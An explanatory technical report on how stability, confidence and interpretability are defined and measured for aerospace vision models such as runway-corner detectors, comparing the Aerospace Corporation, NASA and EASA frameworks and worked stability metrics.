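# Measuring Stability, Confidence and Interpretability in Aerospace Vision Models

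## How vision models make predictions in aircraft and spacecraft

Engineers increasingly use deep neural networks to interpret images from cameras on aircraft and spacecraft. A deep vision model is a neural network with many layers that turns an image into a prediction, such as a class, a box around an object or a set of points. It might predict where a runway appears in an image from an airliner, or the position and orientation of a satellite ahead of a spacecraft.

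Developers usually judge an aerospace vision model first by its accuracy, the share of its predictions that are right. This average does not show the model's stability, confidence or interpretability, which each need their own measurements. Stability is whether the model gives consistent predictions on ordinary images, confidence is whether its stated confidence drops when a prediction is likely to be wrong, and interpretability is whether a person can find out what produced a given prediction.

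### What the models are for

An airliner that lands automatically follows radio signals from transmitters beside the runway or from navigation satellites. Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* that vehicles and other aircraft on the ground can disturb the runway transmitters' signals, and that jamming or false signals can corrupt satellite navigation. Their team, largely from Airbus, is developing a camera-based landing aid that does not depend directly on either source, though fog and darkness affect a camera in ways they do not affect a radio.

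Cameras can also detect other aircraft in flight. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2023) compares this method with radar. A radar measures range by emitting energy and timing the echo, and engineers can model every step of the detection from known physics. A camera image contains no such measurement, and lighting and weather alter it heavily. Engineers therefore train a network on examples and then analyse its performance statistically.

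A spacecraft servicing another in orbit needs to know its target's pose (position and orientation), and a vision model can help by finding known points on the target's body in an image. Models also analyse satellite images, both on board and on the ground. In *A Framework for Trusted Artificial Intelligence in High-Consequence Environments*, Slingerland and Perry (2021) give the example of a model that finds aircraft in satellite images and sorts them by manufacturer. They wrote the paper for The Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit organisation that advises the US government on space systems.

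### From pixels to a prediction

An image enters the network as an array of numbers. A colour image has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel. At 1024 by 1024 pixels, the size used for the public collection of runway images in *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026), that makes a little over three million numbers. The network passes these numbers through its layers in order. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, a NASA report by Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024), describes each layer as a set of nodes with biases, connected by links with weights. A node multiplies each incoming number by the weight of its link, adds up the products and the bias, and applies a simple non-linear function to the sum, such as one that replaces negative values with zero.

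Many image networks apply the same small set of weights at every place in the image. This produces a grid, called a feature map, with high values wherever a certain pattern occurs. Early maps tend to respond to edges and patches of colour, while later maps tend to respond to larger patterns, such as the painted stripes at the end of a runway. The maps become coarser and more numerous from layer to layer. The last layers use them differently depending on the task.

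For a class, the network computes a score $z_i$ for each possible class, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The softmax function converts scores of 2, 1 and 0 for "runway", "taxiway" and "road" into 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Engineers call these values class probabilities and often take the largest as the model's confidence. Softmax makes the values add up to one whatever the scores are, but it does not guarantee that predictions with a value of 0.67 are correct 67% of the time.

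A network that predicts boxes outputs many candidates for each image, each with four coordinates and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The landing system described in *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (2026) keeps the candidate with the highest score if that score exceeds a set threshold. At an airport with parallel runways, the confidence score therefore determines which runway the rest of the system works on.

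Keypoints are the individual points that a task requires a model to locate. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) uses a coarse grid, called a heatmap, for each keypoint. A softmax over all the cells gives each cell a share of the total, and the predicted position is the average of the cells' positions weighted by those shares. If three neighbouring cells in columns 10, 11 and 12 have shares of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the predicted point lies at column 11.1. Because the average can fall between cells, the method can locate a runway corner to within a fraction of a pixel despite the coarse grid.

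The weights come from training, in which developers supply images with the correct predictions, called labels. A learning algorithm compares the network's predictions with the labels, computes a loss (a number that grows with the errors) and changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. After many rounds, the developers fix the weights, and the model no longer learns in use. Gariel and colleagues list five things that determine such a model's behaviour: the training code, the initial weights, the training data, the code that runs the model, and the input image. Only the image changes in flight, so if the code is deterministic, the same image always produces the same prediction. A fixed model is unstable when nearly identical images produce different predictions.

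### Four corners and a position

When an aircraft with a forward-facing camera approaches a runway, a model can locate the runway's four corners in the image, and a conventional program can compute the aircraft's position from them. Bougacha and colleagues describe three stages. A detector puts a box around the runway, another model finds the corners inside the cropped image, and a geometric calculation, which need not involve learning, gives the pose. Errors in one stage affect the later ones. According to *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025), the crop must contain the whole runway but be small enough that resizing it does not displace the corners. Klushyn and colleagues avoid the crop by using a network from the YOLO family of fast detectors that outputs boxes and corners in a single pass.

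The geometric stage relies on a survey of the airport, which supplies the true position of each corner on the ground. For any supposed pose of the aircraft, the camera's optics determine where the corners ought to appear. The program searches for the pose $\beta$ that brings those expected places closest to the corners that the network found:

$$\hat{\beta} = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_{k=1}^{4} \left\| \hat{y}_k - \mathrm{proj}(\xi_k \mid \beta) \right\|^2$$

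Here $\hat{y}_k$ is the pixel position the network predicts for corner $k$, $\xi_k$ is the corner's surveyed position, and proj is the projection through the camera. This is called the Perspective-n-Point problem. If the network also outputs an uncertainty for each corner, the program can give less weight to the uncertain ones. Four corners give eight numbers, a horizontal and a vertical coordinate each, and the pose has six unknowns, which leaves two extra numbers for checking whether the corners agree with one another.

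Small pixel errors in an image can become large errors in estimated position. Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, simulated a runway 50 m wide and 3 km long, with the camera 1 km before its near end and 150 m up. In the image, the near end spans roughly 370 pixels and the far end roughly 90. They gave each corner coordinate a random error with a standard deviation of one pixel and computed a bound that the position error should almost never exceed, even if one corner is badly wrong and no check catches it. Along the runway, the bound was more than 400 m. At a distance of 2 km it exceeded 700 m, but it fell below 140 m when another instrument supplied the aircraft's orientation. Orientation matters because, when the runway is seen head-on, flying forward and tilting the nose shift the corners in almost the same way, so the two are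 hard to distinguish from the corner positions. The sideways and vertical bounds were about a tenth as large. All of these are worst-case bounds from a simulation, far above the typical error.

When an aircraft is very close to the runway, runway corners leave the picture or become hidden. *Keyline Detection with YOLO* (2026) notes that a calculation using only corners may then fail entirely.

### Training, validation and test data

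Developers divide their labelled images into separate sets. Agogino and colleagues distinguish between training data, from which the algorithm learns the weights; validation data, which developers use to tune the model; and test data, on which they evaluate the finished model. A test score means little if developers also used the test images, or near copies of them, for training or tuning.

Near-identical images are common in aviation data because two frames from one approach may be taken a fraction of a second apart. Gariel and colleagues therefore ask that the final test images come from different flights than the development data, and preferably from an independent party. Bougacha and colleagues split their collection by airport, with about half for training and half for testing, so no runway appears in both. Klushyn and colleagues reserve another set for calibration, in which they adjust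 the model's uncertainty estimates to match its actual errors.

Real landing images with exact labels are scarce. *LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2023) released the first version of the public collection, which consisted mostly of synthetic images. The image generator set the camera's position, so it could compute the labels for the runway corners by geometry. People labelled a smaller number of frames from real landings by hand. The second version has around 110,000 images from five sources, three based on satellite pictures and two on flight simulators. Airbus has an internal collection of more than a million real images for the system of Klushyn and colleagues.

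### Normal conditions, and departures from them

An operational design domain is a written description of the conditions in which a system is designed to work. Bougacha and colleagues give one for landing. The aircraft is between 6,000 m and 280 m from the runway threshold, within 3° of the centreline, and on a descent path between 1.8° and 5.2°. It may bank by up to 30° in the segment farthest from the runway, but only by up to 10° in the closest. The runway has the usual striped threshold marking, and the weather is good.

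The network does not explicitly encode these limits. Bougacha and colleagues defined an extended band around the domain, in which a value may be up to twice its limit, and trained one detector only on runways inside the domain. It still found 4,632 of the 8,178 test runways in the band. Whether a model's performance drops outside the domain depends on what it learned, and can only be determined by measurement.

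Because the domain describes the flight and the model receives pixels, Slingerland and Perry classify the inputs themselves as routine or exceptional. Routine inputs fall within the range that the data specification describes as normal for the task. Exceptional inputs fall outside it, and the model's predictions on them may be unreliable. An approach can satisfy every geometric limit above and still produce an exceptional image. *Challenges in the Certification of Computer Vision-Based Systems for Civil Aeronautics* (Boniol, Chan-Hon-Tong and colleagues, 2020) mentions overexposure, which can make a vision system fail even though no hardware has failed and the software has no bug. It is disputed whether anyone can specify a routine range for images precisely enough to test against.

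Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build and test a model and the data the model receives in use. It describes a whole set of images, whereas "routine" and "exceptional" describe single images. Slingerland and Perry describe a model whose training images all happened to be cloud-free, so it performs well only under clear skies. Bougacha and colleagues measured a shift directly by training a detector on images from the flight simulator X-Plane. It did well on other X-Plane images and poorly on images from each of the other four sources, though the scenarios came from the same generator and the sources differed mainly in texture, lighting and rendering. The detector trained on all five sources had the best average. In the landing tests of Klushyn and colleagues, the shift was fog at Charlotte, North Carolina. The model failed in several frames, and its stated uncertainty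 did not consistently reflect the failures.

A shift can occur even when every image is routine. If one test image in twenty shows dusk but an airline flies mostly at dusk, the test average does not describe the airline's flights.

### Two models with the same accuracy

Developers choose what counts as a correct prediction. For boxes, they usually divide the area that the predicted and true boxes share by the total area the two cover together, and set a minimum for the result. The detector that Bougacha and colleagues trained and tested inside the domain scored 0.97 out of 1 on a standard summary of detection performance when the minimum was 0.5, and 0.81 when it was 0.75. In the runway example, a prediction is correct if all four corners lie within two pixels of their true positions.

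Two imaginary models, A and B, are each right on 95 of the same 100 test images. The test team then makes a slightly brighter copy of every image and runs both models again.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the 100 original images | 95 | 95 |
| Confidence on its 95 right predictions | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Confidence on its 5 wrong predictions | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Right on the 100 brighter copies | 95 | 95 |
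| Images that switch between right and wrong | 10 | 0 |

Discarding every prediction with a confidence below 0.5 removes all five of model A's errors on the original images but none of model B's five, which go through to the position calculation. Model B's figure of 0.95 is still correct as an average, because the model is right 95 times in 100. Valentin and colleagues similarly point out that a weather forecaster who announces the same chance of rain every day of the year can match the long-run frequency without helping anyone choose a day. Klushyn and colleagues' aircraft system merges the camera's position estimate with those of other instruments according to their stated uncertainty, so a wrong estimate with high confidence pulls the merged position towards it.

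The ranking reverses on the brighter copies. Model B makes the same predictions as before, including its five mistakes. Model A is again right on 95 images, but it has corrected five mistakes and made five new ones. Its accuracy is unchanged, so a test of stability has to state whether it compares individual predictions or overall performance. Gariel and colleagues warn of this behaviour in real networks, whose outputs can change suddenly between almost identical images.

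The table does not show why a model made a prediction. Suppose every training airport has a bar of lights just before the runway, and model B relies mainly on those lights to predict the positions of the runway's corners. Its scores would stay high at those airports but drop sharply at an airport without the lights. An attribution scores how much each part of the image contributed to a prediction. It might reveal the model's reliance on the lights before that drop occurs, provided it reflects what the network computes.

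In plain terms, and leaving aside the competing definitions in aerospace documents, the three attributes are these:

- Stability is the consistency of a model's predictions across routine inputs.
- Confidence is the number that a model attaches to a prediction to indicate how likely it is to be right.
- Interpretability is how well a person can understand the cause of a prediction.

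## How aerospace bodies define the three attributes

Stability, confidence and interpretability appear together in The Aerospace Corporation's Trusted AI Framework, which Slingerland and Perry issued in April 2020 and revised in September 2020 and May 2021. The framework is a set of definitions and recommended practices for space and defence programmes. It has no legal force, and it covers AI in general. NASA and the European aviation regulator sometimes use different terms for these properties or apply the same terms to other properties.

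### Why split trust into attributes

Slingerland and Perry argue that "trust" is too vague to test as a whole. They call it a suitcase word, Marvin Minsky's term for a word that holds many different ideas. Two engineers may both distrust a satellite's image classifier, one because it gives different answers on nearly identical images, the other because it assigns high confidence to wrong answers. These problems need different tests and different fixes, so the framework divides trust into attributes that a team can measure one at a time.

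They also argue that the programme manager's duty to quantify and bound risk often keeps AI out of critical systems, and that a manager can plan and pay for specific measurements. They propose that the amount of trust a programme needs depends on how critical the function is to the mission, how complex the algorithm is, and how autonomously it acts.

Slingerland and Perry accept that any such list leaves things out, and mention privacy and close teamwork between people and machines as needs that their attributes do not fully cover. The attributes also depend on one another, which is a harder problem. Stability concerns routine inputs and a separate attribute concerns recognising exceptional ones, so both rely on the same boundary between routine and exceptional. If a team wrongly leaves light haze out of the routine range, its stability tests never include haze, and its detector for exceptional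 inputs raises alarms on ordinary hazy days.

Measuring the attributes is the middle step of the framework. Before it, a team specifies the task and the data, including where routine inputs end. After it, the team monitors the model in service and keeps a way to interrupt it. The slides of May 2021 define the attributes and propose measures or tools for each:

| Attribute | Meaning | Proposed measures and tools |
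|---|---|---|
| Stability | Consistent predictions on routine inputs | Google's Robustness Metrics library, for results on unfamiliar data and under natural changes to an input |
| Confidence and uncertainty | Sureness that matches performance, and recognition of exceptional inputs | Monte Carlo dropout, deep ensembles, prediction intervals, expected calibration error, reliability diagrams, an autoencoder test |
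| Interpretability | How well a user understands and agrees with an attribution | Information transfer rate, statistics of the model's internal representations, trials with users |
| Adversarial robustness | Consistent outputs when someone alters an input to mislead the model | IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox |
| Familiarity | How often a user correctly predicts what the model will do | "Shadow mode", in which operators compare the model's outputs with their own decisions |
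| Fairness | The amount of bias affecting a subgroup | Microsoft's Fairlearn and Google's fairness measures |

The entries for confidence serve different purposes. Monte Carlo dropout runs one image through the network many times with random nodes switched off, and deep ensembles run it through several separately trained networks. In both, disagreement between the outputs suggests that the prediction is uncertain. A prediction interval is a range meant to contain the true value. Expected calibration error and reliability diagrams compare a model's stated confidence with the share of its predictions that are right. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it. If the rebuilt version is poor, the original is probably unlike the training data.

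The information transfer rate is the agreement between a user and the model divided by the time the user takes to label an input. A user who agrees with the model on 90% of images and takes three seconds per image has a rate of 0.30 per second. If another style of explanation lowers agreement to 80% but cuts the time to 1.6 seconds, the rate rises to 0.50. The formula does not account for whether the model is correct, so users who quickly accept its mistakes raise the score.

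Slingerland and Perry set no minimum scores for the attributes. They illustrate the framework with SceptreML, a tool in development that alerts operators to unusual activity on the networks of space ground systems. For SceptreML, stability means handling normal traffic consistently. Without it, the tool may raise so many false alarms that operators ignore it or switch it off. They had not yet applied the framework to SceptreML, so the example shows how the attributes relate to a real system but is not evidence that measuring them improves the system.

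### Consistent predictions or consistent performance

The May 2021 revision renamed "reproducibility" to "stability". Slingerland and Perry define stability on the main slide as the consistency of a model's predictions on routine inputs, but in the glossary at the end of the slides they define it as the consistency of the model's performance. Their companion paper for policymakers, *A Framework for Developing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, also uses the performance wording.

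The performance wording may be left over from the attribute's old name. In one check that the companion paper recommends, an independent group receives the data, the specification and the expected results, and tries to obtain the same performance. This tests whether a result is reproducible rather than whether two similar images receive similar predictions, which is the problem the main slide describes.

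Model A in the earlier table is stable by one definition and unstable by the other. Its accuracy was the same on the brighter copies, but ten of its predictions switched between right and wrong.

The definitions can also conflict in the opposite direction. Suppose a landing model must again place every runway corner within two pixels. On 100 clear images, its worst corner is always 1.5 pixels off. On slightly darker copies, the error for that corner grows to 2.5 pixels, and the other predictions don't move. The model counts as stable under a test that lets predictions move by up to one pixel, even though the number of images it gets right falls from 100 to zero.

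Comparing predictions needs no labels, so a team can brighten a million frames from real flights and count how often the predictions change. But a model that always returned the same four corners would get a perfect score, so the comparison means little without a measure of accuracy. Comparing performance avoids that problem but needs labels, and it can miss changes in predictions whose effects on performance cancel out.

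The tools in the slides fit partly under each of the two definitions. Google's library covers stability under natural changes to an image, which fits the main slide well. It also covers results on data unlike the training data, which is closer to the performance wording. Those results belong under either definition only if the unfamiliar data still fall within the routine range.

### Understanding a cause or agreeing with it

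The main slide on interpretability defines it as how well a user can "understand and agree with" an attribution, while the glossary and the companion paper define it only as how well a user can understand the cause of a prediction.

The two definitions give different results for the imaginary landing model that locates runway corners by the bar of lights in front of the runway. Suppose an attribution correctly highlights the lights. An engineer sees at once that the model relies on them and objects, because some airports have no such lights. The model is highly interpretable under the companion paper's definition, but it scores badly under the main slide's definition because the engineer disagrees, even though the explanation has exposed a dangerous fault.

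Now suppose the attribution highlights the painted stripes on the runway while the network still computes the corners from the lights. The engineer agrees with the explanation and approves the model, but has misunderstood how it finds the corners. This failure is more serious because nothing prompts anyone to look further, and user trials and the information transfer rate might not reveal it.

Slingerland and Perry give the example of a detector that marks an object as hostile and starts targeting. They write that a clear attribution gives the user the confidence to allow the engagement. An explanation that the user finds convincing would give the same confidence even if it did not reflect the detector's computation.

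The companion paper also distinguishes explainability from interpretability. A model is explainable if attributions are available, and interpretable only if they also make the prediction easier for the user to understand. Developers are supposed to work out with users which explanations are useful. Usefulness and faithfulness still need separate tests, since a simple, quick explanation can be wrong about what the network computed.

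### Uncertainty as recognition of unusual inputs

Most engineers use "uncertainty" to mean the possible error in a prediction, such as a spread in pixels around a runway corner. Slingerland and Perry use it to mean the ability to recognise that an input is exceptional, which is more commonly called out-of-distribution detection. They call the model's certainty "confidence", which should match its actual performance over all inputs.

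The two senses of uncertainty, how large the expected error is and how exceptional the input is, can give opposite results. A runway seen from far away covers few pixels, so the expected error in its predicted corners is large. The input is still routine if the distance is within the operational design domain and the image is clear. Conversely, a model may draw an accurate box around an aircraft of a type absent from its training data. A detector of exceptional inputs should flag that image even though the error is small.

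Slingerland and Perry ask that a model's confidence fall on unfamiliar inputs. If the model that sorts aircraft by manufacturer was trained only on data from North American airports, its confidence should drop when it is shown aircraft from rare or unknown manufacturers elsewhere. But they warn that many models are highly confident and wrong on such inputs, so this requirement is not enough by itself. A separate detector is a second defence for cases where the confidence figure fails. According to the companion paper, it usually requires an additional technique outside the model.

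Slingerland and Perry also apply the word "confidence" to people. They define trusted AI as having "actionable confidence" that an algorithm meets its users' objectives. A model that reports 0.99 on every image does not justify that confidence.

### Two projects at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory

The Aerospace Corporation looked for real cases at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), the NASA centre that builds planetary rovers and probes. *Space Applications of a Trusted AI Framework* (Mandrake, Doran and colleagues, 2022) applies the framework to two projects. MAARS is a set of algorithms meant to run on board a rover and make it safer and more productive. OWLS combines instruments, including a microscope and a mass spectrometer, with software meant to search for life on an icy moon and decide which results to send to Earth first. Both are meant to work with very little manual control. The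 team also asked JPL staff who develop autonomous systems what they would need in order to trust such systems.

The main practical result was that the framework had to change. *Adapting a Trusted AI Framework to Space Mission Autonomy* (Amini, Ono and colleagues, 2022) reports considerable updates to fit the framework's steps to space exploration. The paper uses the mission's criticality and key stakeholders to estimate how much trust a system requires, whereas the 2021 slides used criticality, complexity and autonomy. The projects were still planning to use AI for critical tasks, so this work could show whether mission engineers find the framework usable, but not whether high scores on its attributes predict good behaviour in flight.

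The Aerospace Corporation has kept the framework. Its May 2026 AI strategy lists implementing it as a current action, to verify, validate and test mission-critical systems (The Aerospace Corporation, 2026).

### NASA's comparison of stability and robustness

The NASA report by Agogino and colleagues deals with aircraft, and it uses "robustness" where Slingerland and Perry say "stability". Before settling on a definition, they compared four earlier documents on machine learning in aviation, which use the two words in four ways:

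| Use of the words | What has to hold | Under which conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | The predicted class stays the same, or a numerical output changes by a limited amount | Limited changes to expected inputs |
| Robustness and stability as synonyms | Small changes in the input produce only small changes in the output | Small changes to the input |
| Robustness, in ordinary and adverse conditions alike | The system keeps its level of performance | All foreseeable operating conditions |
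| Stability in ordinary conditions, robustness in adverse ones | For stability, the model keeps its intended responses within set tolerances | For stability, limited changes within the operational design domain |

A supplier who calls a model "robust" may have tested it on slightly brighter images, on a full range of weather or on inputs that an attacker has altered. The claim means little unless the supplier also states how the inputs changed and which aspects of the model's behavior stayed the same.

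Agogino and colleagues propose that a model is robust if it keeps its intended behaviour when its input varies within stated bounds. Under this definition, consistent predictions are not enough to make a model robust. Model B in the earlier table was perfectly consistent, but its repeated mistakes are not intended behaviour.

Their definition also covers inputs outside the operational design domain, where a response is robust if it does not violate the model's requirements. A landing model that reports no runway in thick fog could count as robust if its requirements allow it to give no answer. Slingerland and Perry would class such an image as exceptional, and stability would not apply to it.

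Agogino and colleagues do not require robustness at decision boundaries, where a tiny change in the image can change the answer. For example, as a runway slowly disappears into haze, a detector has to switch from "runway" to "no runway" at some point. A test team has to know where these boundaries lie, or it will count necessary changes in the answer as failures.

Generalisability, a separate property, is a model's ability to perform as required on inputs from the operational design domain that its developers did not use. Engineers estimate it from the generalisation gap, the difference between the model's performance on training data and in use. They cannot know performance in use in advance, so they substitute performance on test data. If a model is wrong on 2% of its training images and 5% of its test images, the estimated gap is three percentage points. The companion paper's version of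 stability, consistent performance on routine inputs, is closer to generalisability than to NASA's robustness.

On interpretability, Agogino and colleagues focus more on the model's design than on explanations added later. They favour models whose logic a person can inspect, such as decision trees, which consist of readable rules, and nearest-neighbour methods, which base each decision on similar training examples. They suggest combining a deep network with a nearest-neighbour step, because inspectable models usually handle only limited problems. The network turns the image into a compact internal representation, and the nearest-neighbour step makes the decision from it. A reviewer can then see the training examples behind a decision, but not why the network placed them close together.

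Agogino and colleagues mostly use "confidence" to mean people's justified confidence that a component will do its job. Requirements for a component may include probabilities and confidence levels, but calibration is not among the model properties the report singles out. Agogino and colleagues wrote it to inform the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), whose policy work inspired their categories of evidence: operating context, requirements, data, performance, architecture and verification. They leave it to a later revision to specify how much evidence is enough for a function of a given criticality.

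### What European authorities ask for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone further towards setting rules. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) groups its expectations under AI assurance, transparency and explainability, human oversight, and ethics. Of stability, confidence and interpretability, some fit these groups better than others.

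Stability falls under AI assurance. EASA expects evidence, including robustness tests, that a system performs its intended function safely and reliably within its declared operational domain. It suggests that authorities ask whether the evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions, and how applicants verified the model's generalisation and robustness. The Aerospace Corporation limits stability to routine inputs, so demonstrating it would answer these questions only in part.

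For explainability, EASA wants users, organisations and authorities to have the information they need to understand a system's intended function, limitations, assumptions and outputs. This includes more than the reasons for a single prediction. For example, a written statement that a landing aid has never processed images of snow-covered runways would contribute to explainability in EASA's sense, even though it would not explain any of the model's predictions. The required level of explanation depends on the safety and operational context.

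The conference paper has no entry for a model's confidence in its predictions. The closest items are monitoring performance and data drift in service, and a warning that people may trust a system's outputs too much or too little. An applicant could use calibration results to address either item, but the paper does not list them as evidence.

EASA also scales the effort to the risk and to how far people rely on the system. Its Level 1 covers AI that assists a person, Level 2 covers automatic decisions or actions under human oversight, and Level 3 covers operations with little or no human intervention in real time. A camera system that only shows a pilot the aircraft's estimated position would probably be Level 1, and one that steers under the pilot's supervision would probably be Level 2.

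EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI in aviation, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that respond to the European Union AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. EASA expects the proposal to maintain the current level of safety, and wants a framework that can later extend to other parts of aviation. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, the consultation ran for three months, and EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to incorporate the general framework into the rules for each domain. The rules listed in EASA's terms of reference for this work include those on aircrew, air traffic controllers and aerodromes.

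In March 2024, EASA issued the second edition of its AI guidance, a concept paper on machine learning at Levels 1 and 2. It published a draft third edition on 3 June 2026, which EASA (2026) describes as the last concept paper planned under its current roadmap. The draft adds Level 3, as well as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules or knowledge. Comments were due by 12 August, and EASA still called the edition "proposed" in its September conference paper.

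The industry bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, its European counterpart, have jointly drafted a standard for machine learning in aviation, ARP6983/ED-324, which they once aimed to publish in June 2026. European space projects have a separate machine-learning handbook, ECSS-E-HB-40-02A.

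## The case for testing stability on sampled images

The most direct way to measure stability is to run the finished model on many images from its operational design domain and on controlled variations of those images, then compare the predictions. Gariel and colleagues, who worked at Xwing, a developer of autonomous cargo aircraft, list this sensitivity testing as a separate step from the usual performance tests.

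No team can test every image a camera might take, so one proposal is to estimate performance from a sample and set separate error-rate limits for particular conditions. For a model that detects other aircraft, the limits might allow more errors in rare, less dangerous situations, as long as the model performs well when the other aircraft is very close.

Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, extend this approach to runway detection. They treat the network as a black box, so testers look only at its inputs and outputs. They argue that network designs change too quickly to certify individually, and that allowing only interpretable models would sacrifice performance. They compare their approach with the qualification of hardware.

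Some researchers prefer to test stability on sampled images that vary in distance, weather or time of day rather than in individual pixel values. Mathematical proofs over whole regions of inputs give a stronger guarantee, but they are slow on large networks. A model that passes tests on sampled images may still fail on images between them.

### Four measures of change

Suppose a team has $N$ test images $x_1, \dots, x_N$ and a change $T$, such as darkening. For a model $f$ that predicts a class, the rate of changed class is the share of images whose class differs after the change:

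$$R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[f(T(x_i)) \neq f(x_i)\right]$$

The term in the sum is one if the class changes and zero if it doesn't.

For a model that predicts runway corners, the team measures displacement, the distance in pixels between a corner's predicted positions before and after the change. If the change moves the picture, the team first moves the original prediction by the same amount. For a model that predicts boxes, the team computes the overlap ratio between the boxes predicted before and after the change. Developers use the same ratio to compare a predicted box with the true one, but here both boxes are predictions, so the team needs no labels.

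Loss of accuracy does need labels. It is the model's accuracy on the unchanged images minus its accuracy on the changed ones.

The four measures can give conflicting results for a single image. In this hypothetical example, a model predicts the runway's corners on an original image and on a darker copy. Positions are in pixels from the top left of the image.

| Corner | Original | Darker copy | Displacement |
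|---|---|---|---|
| Near left | (300, 700) | (301, 700) | 1 |
| Near right | (670, 700) | (670, 702) | 2 |
| Far left | (440, 520) | (443, 524) | 5 |
| Far right | (530, 520) | (530, 520) | 0 |

The model predicts "runway" for both images, and the boxes around the two sets of corners overlap almost perfectly, at 0.99. The corners move by two pixels on average, but the far left corner moves by five. If the original prediction was exactly right and every corner must be within two pixels of its true position, the prediction on the copy is wrong.

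Suppose the team repeats the test on 200 images. The model is right on 190 of the originals and 171 of the darker copies. Its accuracy falls from 95% to 85.5%, a loss of 9.5 percentage points, or a tenth of the original.

The constant model from the previous section, which gives the same four corners for every image, scores perfectly on all four measures, including a loss of accuracy of zero. If one image in 200 shows a runway in that position, the model is right on that image before and after the darkening, and its accuracy stays at 0.5%.

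The share of images that a model gets right both before and after the change can measure stability and accuracy together. In the earlier comparison of two models with the same accuracy, model A scores 90% and model B 95%, while the constant model scores 0.5%. Shifting the images also detects the constant model, because when an image moves ten pixels to the right, the predicted corners should move with it, and the constant model's corners stay in place.

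### Corrupted photographs and neighbouring frames

The best-known benchmarks for this kind of test use everyday photographs. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, started from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. For ImageNet-C, they applied 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, fog, snow and heavy compression, each at five levels of severity. They scored a network on corruption $c$ by adding its error rates $E_{s,c}$ over the five severities $s$ and dividing by the same sum for AlexNet, a network from 2012:

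$$\mathrm{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}}$$

A network's average error over all 15 corruptions falls when the network becomes more accurate in general, even if corruption reduces its accuracy by just as much as before. A second score therefore subtracts each network's error on clean images first. Newer networks did much better than AlexNet on the first score, but the second barely changed, so most of the apparent gain in robustness was a gain in ordinary accuracy.

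ImageNet-P consists of short image sequences in which a change, such as a tilt or a brightening, grows a little from frame to frame. For most kinds of change, the score is the share of neighbouring frame pairs whose predicted classes differ. A sequence of 31 frames has 30 such pairs, so if the predicted class changes three times, the score is 0.1. This score compares a model's predictions with each other, whereas ImageNet-C compares performance.

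Hendrycks and Dietterich ask developers not to train on the corruptions used in the test. This matters for runway models too. Durand and colleagues randomly added artificial blur, fog, rain, snow and sun flare to their training images. A test with the same effects would measure stability only under changes that the training already covered, and results on other changes could be worse. It is also unclear whether gains on artificial changes carry over to real weather.

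Neighbouring frames of real video differ in small ways that nobody had to design. In *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019) had people check that the frames in each group looked alike, and counted a network as right only if it classified every frame in the group correctly. The median drop in accuracy was 16% on one collection of videos and 10% on another.

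In a landing video, the aircraft's motion indicates how far the runway corners should move between frames. A light aircraft flying at 36 metres per second, with a camera that takes six images per second, moves six metres between frames. At 1 km from the runway, the near end appears about 0.6% wider in the next frame, or about two pixels if it spans 370. If the predicted width jumps by ten pixels, the prediction is unstable. Corner positions are harder to compare than the width, because a slight movement of the aircraft's nose shifts all the corners together.

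### Changes in runway images

Synthetic runway images suit controlled tests because a team can render the same view with a different sky and keep the same corner labels. The LARD collection also lets a team compare image sources, as in the earlier test of a detector trained on a single flight simulator.

*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), a report for the FAA, makes a similar comparison for lighting. It studies a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft's nose aligned with the runway after touchdown. A small network receives a greyscale image reduced to 8 by 16 pixels and predicts the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline and its heading. The images come from a public collection made in a flight simulator, with about 45,000 training images and 6,600 test images for each of four conditions.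 The table gives each network's squared error, summed over the two outputs.

| Trained on | Morning | Afternoon | Overcast | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 2.32 | 4.74 | 2.94 | 103.40 |
| Afternoon | 3.91 | 3.27 | 3.27 | 68.90 |
| Overcast | 2.62 | 3.88 | 1.17 | 78.47 |
| Night | 69.61 | 71.08 | 58.09 | 21.59 |
| All four | 3.23 | 3.73 | 2.73 | 15.74 |

The network trained on afternoon images performs just as well under an overcast sky, but its error is 21 times as large at night. Training on all four conditions removes most of this increase. The night error is still four to six times the error in each of the other conditions, which an average over all conditions would hide. The score also combines a distance and an angle, so it does not show which of the two got worse. And because it compares performance on separate sets of images, it does not show how far any single prediction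 moved.

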